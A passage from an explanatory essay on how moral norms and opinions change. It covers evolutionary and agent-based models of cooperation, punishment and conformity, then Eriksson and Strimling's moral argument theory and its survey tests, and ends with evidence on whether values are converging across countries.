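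Interacting with neighbours doesn't always sustain cooperation, however. For the prisoner's dilemma played on a grid, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes one set of payoffs that wipes out cooperation within six generations, another that lets cooperators and cheats coexist, and a third that keeps their territories shifting indefinitely. Alexander's *The Structural Evolution of Morality* examines cooperation, trust and fairness on several other kinds of network, including small-world networks, in which a few long-distance links connect local clusters, and networks whose links change.

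Critics questioned how much of Skyrms's result depended on the favourable correlation. If greedy people can recognise and avoid one another, and always find modest partners, they get six coins each while fair players get five. *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* answered such criticism with a spatial model that converges on fairness more reliably than Skyrms's original. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* objects that the results change greatly once the model includes a genetic basis for bargaining behaviour. This objection is less of a problem if fairness is a custom that people copy than if it is an inherited disposition.

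The game also covers only the easiest case, in which no player is poorer, has worked harder or has a prior claim. Most moral disputes about distribution are about those differences. The 62 per cent figure also depends on treating every starting mixture as equally likely, but no actual society started with a random set of customs.

### Conformity

People also copy what is common, whatever it pays. The standard equation for this conformist transmission gives the change in a trait's share p in one step:

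Δp = D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

One way to derive the equation is to assume that each learner observes three people. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If two of the three have the trait, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 2/3, but a conformist adopts it with probability (2 + D)/3. When D is 0.3, that is about 77 per cent instead of 67. Averaging over all possible groups of three gives the equation.

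*The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) starts from the fact that genetically similar people in similar environments often live very differently because they have learned different beliefs and values. Conformity could help to produce these differences. If 60 per cent of one village and 40 per cent of another follow a custom, and the strength of conformity (D) is 0.3, the custom gains 1.4 percentage points in the first village and loses 1.4 in the second in one step. It would pass 90 per cent in the first village after 13 steps, and the villages drift apart until nearly everyone in the first follows the custom and almost nobody in the second does.

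Conformity can also stop a norm with a higher payoff from spreading. Suppose the payoff advantage adds 0.1 × p(1 − p) to the norm's growth in each step. This advantage alone would spread the norm from any starting share, but with conformity at D = 0.3, the norm spreads only if more than a third of people already follow it. Surveys over a long period could in principle detect this combination. A constant advantage alone raises the log odds steadily, whereas adding conformity slows the rise while a view is rare and speeds it up once the view is common.

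### Punishment, and punishing those who don't punish

Axelrod also studied punishment, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his simulation, 20 people each have a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. Each round, everyone gets a chance to cheat and knows the probability that any given person will see it. They cheat if their boldness exceeds that probability. A cheat gains 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 19 people. Each witness punishes the cheat with a probability equal to the witness's vengefulness. When this happens, the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After four rounds, the most successful people leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional random changes to the copies' traits.

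In this version, vengeful people lose out by punishing cheats while everyone shares the benefit, so they tend to die out and cheating takes over. Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. People could now also punish anyone they saw letting a cheat off, with the same losses as before, and they were as vengeful toward these people as toward cheats. The norm against cheating became established in all five runs of 100 generations each.

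In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm nearly always held after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When everyone is vengeful, people cheat only if they have almost no chance of being seen. Anyone who sees them cheat is then just as unlikely to be caught ignoring it, so punishing no longer benefits the witness. Vengefulness gradually declines while cheating is rare, and by the time cheating returns, too few people are willing to punish it.

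Axelrod's payoffs were also extreme. A person could gain at most 3 points per round by cheating but lose up to 171 for it, and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the points lost through metanorm punishment to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the reward for cheating from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost every run, because more frequent cheating exposed the people who failed to punish. In this model, a norm may therefore survive better when people are often tempted to break it. Galan and Izquierdo add that this depends on the same trait governing both the punishment of cheaters and the punishment of people who fail to punish them, although a later replication got norms to emerge with separate traits.

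A more general problem is why anyone punishes at all. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, punishers provide a public good, so people who cooperate without punishing can exploit them. If punishing benefits the punishers more than it harms them, they can spread at first, but not beyond a modest share of the population.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can sustain a norm whether or not it does any good, provided that people who fail to punish are also punished and the penalties exceed the cost of obeying. Suppose a dress code costs each person 5 a year and benefits nobody. Breaking it brings a penalty of 10, failing to punish a breach also brings a penalty of 10, and punishing costs 1. Once everybody enforces the code, each person does best by obeying it and punishing breaches, even if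 they would all prefer to be rid of it. The same penalties could sustain honest trade or a rule against helping outsiders.

A norm may be stable once it is common, but that doesn't explain how it became common. Punishment is hard to establish because a lone punisher in a large group bears the whole burden of disciplining everyone. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) point out that people often gang up on free riders when doing so is worth the effort, whereas punishers in earlier models acted independently. If people punish only when enough others are willing to join in, they share the burden, and the practice can spread even if punishers are rare at first.

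### Competition between groups

If punishment can stabilise nearly any norm, it cannot explain why so many societies have norms that support cooperation. One possible explanation is cultural group selection. When a group's norms help it prosper, it grows, conquers its neighbours, attracts migrants or is imitated by other groups, so its norms spread at the expense of others. Conformity and punishment help by keeping people within each group alike and groups different from one another.

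In a simple example, two groups have 100 people each, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Free riders do better inside each group, so cooperation falls by five percentage points in both. If the first group grows to 160 people while the second stays the same size, cooperators rise from 50 to 52 per cent of the total. If the first grows only to 120, cooperators fall to 48 per cent. Whether cooperation spreads overall depends on how much groups differ and how strongly those differences affect their success.

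The main objections also apply here. Migration makes groups more alike, and people may copy a successful free rider nearby instead of a successful society farther away. A group can prosper because of its harbour or soil, and its norms then spread whether or not they contributed. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of group extinction in New Guinea to estimate that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through group extinction. That is too slow to explain attitudes that reversed within forty years, though imitation between groups could be quicker.

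According to the theory, norms spread when they help one group against others. These can include loyalty in war and contempt for foreigners as easily as honesty, so the norms that spread are not necessarily good ones.

### The tendency to internalise norms

So far the people in these models have obeyed norms because they benefited from doing so. Many real people keep a promise even when breaking it would be safe and profitable, because they have internalised the norm, meaning they have come to want to follow it for its own sake. An extension of an agent-based model by Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson (2017) simulates how this tendency could evolve.

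The model has 500 groups of 16 members each. Over 40 rounds, members decide whether to contribute to a joint effort and whether to punish those who don't. Their decisions are influenced by two inherited traits: how much they care about a moral rule that makes cooperation, punishment or both praiseworthy, and how much they want to do what most of their group does. Someone with 0.3 on the first trait and 0 on the second gives 70 per cent of their weight to material payoff. Everyone starts at 0.05 or below on both. Groups with more cooperation are more likely to reproduce, individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, and half of each group moves elsewhere every generation. The simulations covered 121 combinations of how praiseworthy the rule made each behaviour, with 25 runs of 30,000 generations for each.

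Concern for the moral rule evolved, reaching between 0.2 and 0.4, mainly when the rule placed sufficiently more value on punishment than on cooperation. More than 80 per cent of people then cooperated. When the rule gave cooperation its highest value of 1 and punishment 0.5, cooperation almost never emerged and averaged about 3 per cent. People who internalise such a rule are easy to exploit, whereas people who internalise a duty to punish make free riding less worthwhile for everyone else. Successful groups combined committed punishers with selfish people who cooperated to avoid punishment.

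When the wish to follow the majority started near zero, it did not evolve. But when it started at an average of 0.3, presumably having evolved for other purposes, cooperation appeared under many more conditions. At the setting that had produced 3 per cent cooperation, the rate now exceeded 70 per cent. Populations that relied on conformity averaged 39 per cent cooperation, and those that relied on punishment averaged 86 per cent. Many populations relied first on conformity and later on punishment, so conformity seems to have helped them get to the higher rate.

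These results depend on how people learn. In the main simulations, each generation started with random behaviour. When children copied their parents instead, conformity preserved defection so well that cooperation could not get started. The moral rule was also set from outside the model and could only encourage cooperation and punishment, so the model does not show where a rule comes from or whether people would internalise a harmful one just as readily. Thirty thousand human generations is roughly 750,000 years, and the model concerns the origin of a capacity for morality. Recent changes in moral opinion have all taken place among people who already had that capacity.

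### Committed minorities

A small group can overturn an established convention if its members refuse to follow it. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members met in random pairs and earned money if both gave the same name to a picture. After a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers joined and always used the same alternative name. Most of the other members switched to it when these newcomers made up about a quarter of the group or more, but the old name survived when they made up less.

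That is far below the 75 per cent needed in the stag hunt. One reason is that the two names had equal payoffs, so neither was a safer choice. Another is that committed people recruit others, who then add to the pressure on everyone else. If each uncommitted person in a large population uses whichever name most of their last three partners used, a committed minority of just over 11 per cent is enough to convert everybody. If people remember five partners, it takes nearly 17 per cent. Longer memories make a convention harder to overturn, so the threshold is not always a quarter.

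Applying the figure to morality is also risky. People in the experiment had no reason to care which name won and were paid to agree. Someone who thinks abortion is murder gains nothing by matching a stranger who thinks it is a right. The experiment fits norms that people follow mainly because others do, such as forms of address, much better than convictions they would hold alone. A committed quarter of the population could also just as well bring back the old name.

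### Many possible agreements

These models treat norms less symmetrically than the influence models do, because norms differ in their payoffs. They can therefore explain why a population switches norms and then keeps the new one. But they usually have several stable outcomes, and which one a population reaches depends on starting conditions or chance. Two societies could therefore agree almost unanimously on opposite moral rules, with people in each sincerely believing in their rule and eager to punish anyone who breaks it.

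The equations don't measure whether one of those agreements is morally better than another. A payoff can be money, status, safety or children, and the model includes only the payoffs of the people in it. A norm that lets citizens live comfortably off slave labor may be stable if the slaves are too weak to punish anyone.

Some philosophers draw a sceptical conclusion from such explanations. Sharon Street argues that natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched moral facts independent of us. David Copp replies that evolution would favour beliefs that promote peace and cooperation, which any plausible moral theory also values. The bargaining models give Copp some support, since equal division often becomes the norm in them. Boyd and Richerson's result weakens his reply, because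 punishment can preserve norms that benefit nobody, and competition between groups removes such norms slowly if at all.

In recent cases of moral change, it is also hard to find what people gain by adopting the new norm. A straight man who comes to accept homosexuality usually gains nothing material from it. His friends may think better of him, but only if they have already changed their minds, and in the 1980s most people's friends had not.

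## A model in which moral arguments drive opinion change

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm have been developing a theory of long-run opinion change with colleagues since 2015. Their moral argument theory builds on the idea that people may hear an argument they can't answer, even when they gain nothing by changing their minds. In this theory, most arguments persuade nobody, and people hold many of their opinions for other reasons, but public opinion still moves if arguments succeed slightly more often in one direction than in the other.

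The theory sorts moral arguments into two types. Individualizing arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, for example that a law is cruel or denies people their rights. Binding arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, for example that an act betrays one's country or offends God. When researchers ask people what matters to their moral judgments, conservatives rate both types as relevant, while liberals care mostly about individualizing ones. Eriksson and Strimling therefore assume that individualizing arguments can sway nearly everyone and binding arguments only conservatives.

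*Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (Strimling and Eriksson, 2015) proposes that when one group has narrower moral values than another, the narrower group, under certain conditions, moves the whole population toward its position. In the debate over gay marriage, supporters argue mainly from fairness and liberty, and opponents mainly from purity and authority. Liberals, who have the narrower values, respond mainly to the supporters' arguments, while conservatives respond to both kinds. A liberal opponent may therefore change sides and is then hard to win back, but conservatives can switch in either direction.

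This doesn't depend on the narrower values being better. If a large part of some society responded only to purity arguments, and everyone else responded to all kinds of moral argument, the same process would move that society towards purity.

### Why conservatives follow with a lag

At each step of the model, a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion with a small probability d. If that opinion differs from their own, they switch to it with probability s. The exception is liberals who already hold the advantaged opinion, which is the one that individualizing arguments favour. They switch with probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1.

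Let q be the share of liberals in the population, and let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion. Its share in the whole population is then p = ql + (1 − q)c, and the two groups change as follows:

l(t + 1) − l(t) = ds[p − l + a l(1 − p)]

c(t + 1) − c(t) = dsq(l − c)

Suppose half of each group holds the advantaged opinion at the start, liberals make up two thirds of the population, ds is 0.1 and a is 0.4. In the first step, 2.5 per cent of liberals switch to the advantaged opinion (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.6 times as many, or 1.5 per cent, switch away from it, so liberal support rises to 51 per cent. Among conservatives, 2.5 per cent switch each way, so support stays at 50 per cent.

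At the second step, p is 0.5067. Liberal support rises by 0.1 × (0.5067 − 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.51 × 0.4933), or 0.97 percentage points, to 51.97 per cent. Conservative support rises by 0.1 × 2/3 × 0.01, or 0.07 points, to 50.07 per cent. Conservatives' openness to each side has not changed, but they hear the advantaged opinion a little more often because more liberals now hold it.

The gap between the groups widens to about nine points after 27 steps, when 71 per cent of liberals and 62 per cent of conservatives hold the advantaged opinion, and then narrows. A pollster who surveyed this population at steps 10 and 27 would report growing polarization, although both groups were moving toward the same opinion.

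Weighting each equation by the size of its group gives the change in the population as a whole:

p(t + 1) − p(t) = dsqa l(1 − p)

The terms that pull the groups towards each other cancel out, leaving only the effect of the argument advantage. Liberal support can fall for a while if it starts far above conservative support, but the average never falls. Since l stays close to p, the log odds of the advantaged opinion rise at a nearly steady pace. In this example, they rise by about 0.027 per step, and population support reaches 90 per cent after about 80 steps. Doubling the argument advantage or the share of liberals roughly doubles the pace.

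The model therefore has no tipping point. A view held by 1 per cent of people can spread without the committed quarter of the population or favourable network that was often necessary in the payoff models. Any advantage above zero eventually brings everyone to the same side.

With the same values of a and q, the model also requires people to change their minds often. To match the rise in acceptance of homosexuality (0.065 log odds a year), ds must be about 0.24 a year. In an evenly divided population, roughly one person in ten would then change sides every year, and most of these changes would cancel out. A larger advantage would require less switching. Repeated interviews with the same people could show whether they change their moral opinions this often.

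### Which opinions have gained ground

If the theory is right, a measure of argument advantage should predict which opinions spread and how fast. The group's first large test, in 2019, used 44 years of US polls on 74 moral issues. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that an opinion's net support from individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed, while binding arguments explained little.

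In the Institute for Futures Studies' *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling uses this to explain why opinion on gay rights moved so quickly. Fairness arguments are nearly all on one side of that debate. On euthanasia or a ban on pornography, both sides have strong arguments, and opinion has moved more slowly.

In a 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues and 94 societies. To measure argument advantage, they asked each participant a moral question, then had them rate how well each of seven kinds of argument could support their answer, from "not at all applicable" (0) to "very applicable" (1). The participant then rated the same kinds of argument for the opposite answer. An opinion's score is its average rating for harm, fairness and liberty arguments minus the opposite opinion's average for the same three. If someone rates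 these arguments 0.5, 1 and 0.75 for allowing divorce and 0.5, 0.25 and 0 against it, allowing divorce scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The researchers averaged these scores over at least 200 people per question.

The preregistered main analysis covered only issues that surveys had followed in every selected society. It excluded societies that strongly restrict speech, where people may be unable to exchange arguments freely. Across ten issues from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in 50 societies, argument advantage correlated with opinion change at 0.87 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.97). Across 15 issues from the International Social Survey Programme, in 14 societies, the correlation was 0.54 (0.04 to 0.83). With all 33 issues and every available society, it was 0.63 (0.36 to 0.83).

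A selection from the last of these analyses shows both successes and failures. A positive change means that support for the stated opinion grew.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in log odds per decade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| People should be allowed to organize protest marches | 0.39 | 0.14 |
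| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 0.14 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

Support for equal rights for immigrants fell, even though the question concerned people who had entered legally and individualizing arguments clearly favoured equal rights for them. Strimling and colleagues suggest that migration increased over the period, which raised economic and social worries that their list of moral arguments doesn't capture. That is plausible, but it shows how much the theory leaves out by assuming that circumstances stay the same. They don't discuss the result for beating children, which was not among the registered issues. That result fits poorly with a theory in which arguments about harm have special force.

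The theory also predicts faster change where more people are morally liberal. Strimling and colleagues estimated how common this was in 48 societies from how much more people relied on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity. In societies that scored higher, opinion had already moved further toward the side with the argument advantage when the surveys began, and argument advantage had a stronger effect on later change. The evidence for the stronger effect is statistically weaker (p = 0.029). If the effect is real, societies can grow further apart for decades while all moving in the same direction.

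### Evidence about individuals

A correlation across issues shows which opinions spread, but not whether the people who heard the arguments were the ones who changed their minds. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) make this objection to philosophers and psychologists who credit moral reasoning with historical progress. They mainly criticize Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's theory that people improve their views by noticing that they treat similar cases differently.

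A society can become better informed and more tolerant over the same period without the first change causing the second. The two changes may have happened in different people, the tolerance may have come first, or growing wealth may have caused both. Rehren and Blunden find that advocates of reasoning have not ruled out these possibilities for any historical case. Experiments on moral reasoning don't supply the missing evidence, because they usually find small effects. Small effects could add up over a lifetime, but only if people reason about morality often and the effects last. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that establish either condition.

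Moral argument theory avoids part of this criticism, since an argument about harm may work by arousing sympathy, without careful reasoning. But the theory also depends on small effects adding up, and the objection about individuals applies to it directly.

*How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) compares people who often discuss politics with people who seldom do, using two long-running US surveys with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents. In the model, frequent discussion should matter mainly for liberals, because in each encounter they are more likely to switch towards the advantaged opinion than away from it. It should have little or no effect on conservatives, who in the model are equally open to both sides.

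The surveys showed roughly this pattern. Among liberals, a one-standard-deviation increase in discussion frequency was associated with 1.13 times the odds of holding the advantaged opinion, equivalent to an increase in support from 50 to 53 per cent. The effect was larger on issues with a larger argument advantage. Among conservatives, it was close to zero in one survey and slightly negative in the other.

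Eriksson and colleagues controlled for education, age, gender, ethnicity and media use, but they had data from only one point in time on how often people discussed politics. Liberals with firm opinions may simply enjoy political discussion more. The small negative result for conservatives is a weak test of the model, which can produce a small effect in either direction depending on how often conservatives talk to liberals.

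In a 2018 experiment published in 2025, Jansson and Strimling asked Americans how strongly they agreed with nine positions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The positions included banning pornography, legalizing same-sex marriage and avoiding cuts to military spending. About a week later, the participants rated the positions again. Before the second rating, one randomly chosen group read an individualizing argument for each position, a second read binding arguments, and a third read no arguments. For same-sex marriage, the individualizing argument was that a ban is discrimination, and the binding argument was that stable marriages make a stable society.

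In the final sample of 375 people, individualizing arguments raised average agreement by about nine points among both liberals and conservatives, compared with no argument. Binding arguments raised it by eight points among conservatives and had no detectable effect on liberals. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling calls this a "built-in moral tilt."

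This is the most direct support for the model's central assumption, because participants were randomly assigned the arguments they read. However, the shift was modest on a 200-point scale, and participants gave their new ratings right after reading. Nobody checked whether the shift lasted a month, so Rehren and Blunden's question about persistence remains open. Jansson and Strimling also leave open whether people choose their politics to fit their moral concerns or adopt moral concerns that suit their politics. If the second is common, the share of moral liberals, which the model holds fixed, could change along with political loyalties.

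### Arguments chosen to fit a conclusion

People may also take a position first and look for arguments afterwards. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on seven studies by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, with 3,431 American participants. Supporters and opponents of decriminalizing sex work both said harm was important to their position, but how much people cared about harm in general did not predict which side they took. Concern for fairness predicted support, and concern for purity predicted opposition. The studies found the same pattern for abortion.

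In two of the experiments, Morgenroth and colleagues told participants that decriminalization would either increase or reduce harm. Opponents rated harm as highly important when told it would increase, but played it down and emphasized other concerns when told it would decrease.

A defender of moral argument theory can accept much of this. An argument can persuade a listener even if the speaker doesn't care about it, and both Republicans and Democrats in these studies thought that harm arguments would work best on their political opponents, which fits the idea that both sides care about harm. But if people can find a harm argument for whatever they already believe, the advantage may belong to whichever side has more people looking for arguments, rather than to the opinion itself.

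The best reply comes from Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*. They showed 568 Americans questions drawn from a set of 98 and asked them to tick the arguments that could justify each side. They then measured agreement between groups, with 1 meaning identical scores. Agreement between liberals and conservatives was 0.93. Because of random sampling, even two identical populations would have scored only about 0.94. Agreement between people on opposite sides of an issue was 0.82, out of a possible 0.85. If people only recognized arguments that suited them, opponents would have agreed far less.

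Agreement was weaker among opponents in Israel (0.57 out of a possible 0.69) and Brazil (0.53 out of a possible 0.72). The method also gives people a list of arguments, some of which they might never have thought of themselves. And it shows only that people today recognize the same connections, which they may have learned from a debate that one side was already winning.

### Other explanations for the same trends

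Something other than arguments could have favoured the same opinions. Sixteen of the 33 opinions in the 2025 study have an argument advantage of at least 0.3 in either direction. Eleven of these concern sex, marriage or the family, and all eleven moved as predicted. Of the other five, support for protest marches and protest meetings rose as predicted, and views on following instructions at work did not move. Contrary to prediction, support fell for immigrants' rights and for the view that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

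A general trend towards sexual and family freedom could therefore have produced much of the correlation. Some issues also appear more than once. Two of the 33 questions are about homosexuality, and without them the published figures give a correlation of about 0.53. The US polls are a better test in this respect, because they also cover subjects such as free speech, policing and gun law.

Strimling and colleagues calculated a binding advantage in the same way, using arguments from authority, loyalty and purity, and it correlated with opinion change at −0.65. Opinions that people could best defend by appeal to tradition or God tended to lose support. The researchers take this as a sign that individualizing arguments specifically drive change. But the correlation is about as strong as the 0.63 for individualizing arguments, so opinion may have moved because fairness persuades people, or because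 religion and tradition lost their authority.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's modernization theory is closer to the second explanation. It holds that people who grow up in prosperity and security care less about material safety and more about self-expression and individual rights, so the share of moral liberals grows over time. In world society theory, governments adopt the norms of a global elite to gain legitimacy, and those norms may then spread to the population. Strimling and colleagues reply that their theory predicts how fast opinion will change on particular issues, which neither of the others has yet done. That is an advantage, but a theory that makes less precise predictions could still be right about the cause.

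### Predicting change in advance

The arguments were rated decades after the earliest opinion surveys. If an opinion's success makes people see better arguments for it, the ratings would correlate with past change even if arguments had no effect. As evidence against this, the researchers point to the close match between younger and older raters, and between raters in the United States and Greece. But the Greek raters answered in English on an online research platform and had an average age of 32, so they aren't typical of their country.

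Forecasts avoid this problem because the ratings come before the opinion changes being predicted. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next round of the General Social Survey, a major US poll. It compared three methods: assuming no change, extending past trends, and using argument advantage. The third method still needs past polls, but only to estimate how much faster opinions change for each extra point of argument advantage.

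The new survey included 60 of the opinions. The argument-based forecasts were significantly better than assuming no change, which was the test the researchers had set themselves. The improvement was small, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.4 percentage points instead of 5.7. Extending past trends did equally well. The argument-based forecasts got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of the opinions, compared with 60 per cent for past trends.

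The period was hard to forecast. The pandemic had moved the survey from face-to-face interviews to the web, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol also probably shifted views on policing, race and free speech. When Strimling and colleagues left out 14 questions related to these events, the argument-based forecasts got the direction right for 76 per cent of the remaining questions and clearly beat forecasts based on past trends. They decided to exclude those questions after seeing the data, so this result is weaker evidence than the registered one.

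The method looked better over longer periods. Starting from polls up to 2010, it would have predicted opinion in 2018 with a typical error of 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for extrapolating past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. But the researchers collected the ratings of arguments after 2010, so this was not a true forecast.

A successful forecast wouldn't prove that moral arguments cause opinion to change. If people rate the winning side's arguments more highly because they can tell it is winning, their ratings will also predict its next gains. An issue on which opinion has hardly moved would be a better test, since nobody could yet see which side was winning. The theory makes predictions for issues with no polling history, and the published forecasts for the United States run to 2030. By then single events should matter less, and a steady effect of arguments should be easier to distinguish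 from noise.

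## Whether human moral values have been converging

If the argument theory is right, societies move towards the same side of a moral issue, some faster than others. Social scientists have debated for much longer whether countries' values grow more alike as the countries trade, industrialize and watch the same films. Researchers can now check this directly with four decades of surveys.

### Rival forecasts

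Early modernization theorists expected moral values to converge. Some thought globalization and the end of the Cold War would spread a single liberal outlook that puts individual rights first. Others expected industry to break down traditional ways of life wherever it arrived. Either way, poorer countries would come to resemble Western democracies.

Inglehart and Christian Welzel expected values to converge only among countries that grow rich. They expected prosperity to shift people's values, and contact with the West to change little unless living standards also rose. Welzel calls the values that prosperity brings emancipative, meaning that they favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, and expects them to strengthen democracy.

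The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt argued for "multiple modernities", the idea that economic development changes each country in its own way. The political scientist Samuel Huntington expected old religious and linguistic divisions to deepen after the Cold War. If either is right, countries can all grow richer while their values diverge.

### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey included the same 40 questions about values in all seven of its waves between 1981 and 2022. The questions include whether divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified, and which qualities children should learn. In the 76 countries that took part at least twice, 406,185 people answered.

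Two measures show whether these countries moved apart. Both use answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged within each country. Value variation is the standard deviation of the country averages on one question in one wave, which shows how widely countries differ on divorce, for example. Value distinctiveness is the average distance between a single country's answers and those of the median country. If the median score for the importance of hard work is 0.55 and Albania scores 0.57, Albania's distance on that question is 0.02.

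Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, variation between countries rose by 141 per cent on homosexuality, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. Countries tended to diverge more on questions more closely tied to emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54). On the seven questions with the most divergence, average answers became more emancipative in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

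Across all 40 questions, value distinctiveness rose only slightly, by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1. Countries moved apart mainly on questions about sex, the family and the ending of life.

The set of countries also changed from wave to wave, so the spread could have grown just because later waves included more varied places. Several checks make this less likely. The rise was still 0.003 per wave among the 54 countries with at least three waves of data, the 32 with at least four and the 18 with at least five. In a fixed group of 33 countries, distinctiveness was higher in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. The large percentages are less reliable than the trend. Part of the analysis had data from only 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last, so the 141 per cent figure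 probably compares quite different groups.

This slowdown also appears in the seven individual questions that diverged most, where value variation rose mainly over the first five waves and then levelled off.

Meanwhile, neighbouring countries grew more alike. The correlation between two countries' geographic closeness and the similarity of their values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar religions also had more similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location.

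None of the forecasts fits all of this evidence. Values did not converge worldwide. Inglehart and Welzel were right that rich countries tend to share values with other rich countries, but wealth did not have the same effect everywhere. Canada and Hong Kong both went from about $25,000 per person in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. The average score for whether homosexuality can be justified rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The regional and religious clustering looks more like what Eisenstadt and Huntington expected, though it doesn't show that their explanations are correct.

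Disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others, with no general trend. But countries whose citizens agreed more tended to have values further from those of the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians largely agree that divorce and abortion can be justified, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on different values. So individual countries can move toward their own moral consensus while the world as a whole moves further from one.

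### Everyday conduct

People argue openly about abortion and homosexuality, but seldom about everyday norms, such as whether it is acceptable to cry on a bus. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about these everyday norms. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as flirting, eating and arguing, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library and a job interview. Participants rated a random selection of the 150 combinations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate).

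Participants also faced dilemmas, such as whether someone forced to choose should cause pain or be disloyal to their kin. Eriksson and colleagues used the answers to estimate how much each society prioritizes individualizing concerns, such as harm, over binding ones, such as loyalty. Sweden did so most and Ethiopia least. Societies that did so more had more permissive norms overall. They were especially tolerant of behaviour that people find vulgar, but stricter about behaviour that is inconsiderate to others. These differences were modest, and norms varied far more between situations than between societies.

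For 120 of the norms, Eriksson and colleagues could compare their results with a survey from 2000 to 2003. In the 22 societies of their preregistered analysis, the average acceptability rating for crying rose by 0.56 points, and it rose in every society. Ratings rose by 0.48 for listening to music on headphones and by 0.28 for eating. They fell by 0.34 for flirting and by 0.31 for arguing, and both behaviors became less acceptable in at least 18 of the 22 societies. Overall, norms became more permissive by only 0.03 points. An analysis of all 26 societies with data from both periods gave similar results.

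Eriksson and colleagues predicted that people would become stricter about inconsiderate behaviour and more relaxed about vulgarity. The first prediction held, but people also became stricter about vulgarity. The researchers suggest that people may now see public vulgarity as harming others by offending them. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

The study shows similar changes in many places, which is different from convergence. If acceptance of crying rises by half a point everywhere, societies still differ as much as before. The study also used convenience samples, with many students and an average age of 27. Its two surveys were twenty years apart, so they can't show when the changes happened.

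### Two centuries of books

Surveys cover only the last few decades. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that the circle of moral concern has expanded over the centuries from family and tribe to the nation, and is now widening to all of humanity. *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2024) looks for this expansion in 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian.

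Jetter counted words from two groups in a standard dictionary of moral language. Universal words concern care, harm and fairness, and communal words concern loyalty to a group and respect for authority. Jetter measured moral universalism as the percentage of all words that are universal minus the percentage that are communal.

It fell in all six languages. In American English, universal words fell from 0.39 per cent of all words in 1800–1809 to 0.33 per cent in 1990–1999, while communal words rose from 0.65 to 0.72 per cent. The decline remained when Jetter removed the three most common moral words, looked only at fiction, or used a sample capped at 6,000 books a year. In the published version of the study, Jetter (2026) reports the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books.

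Jetter also counted words such as "because" and "effect" as a rough measure of reasoning. When these words became more common, universal and communal words tended to become more common too, and the link was stronger for communal words. This does not support the idea that reasoning mainly widens moral concern, although the use of "because" is weak evidence of how well people reason.

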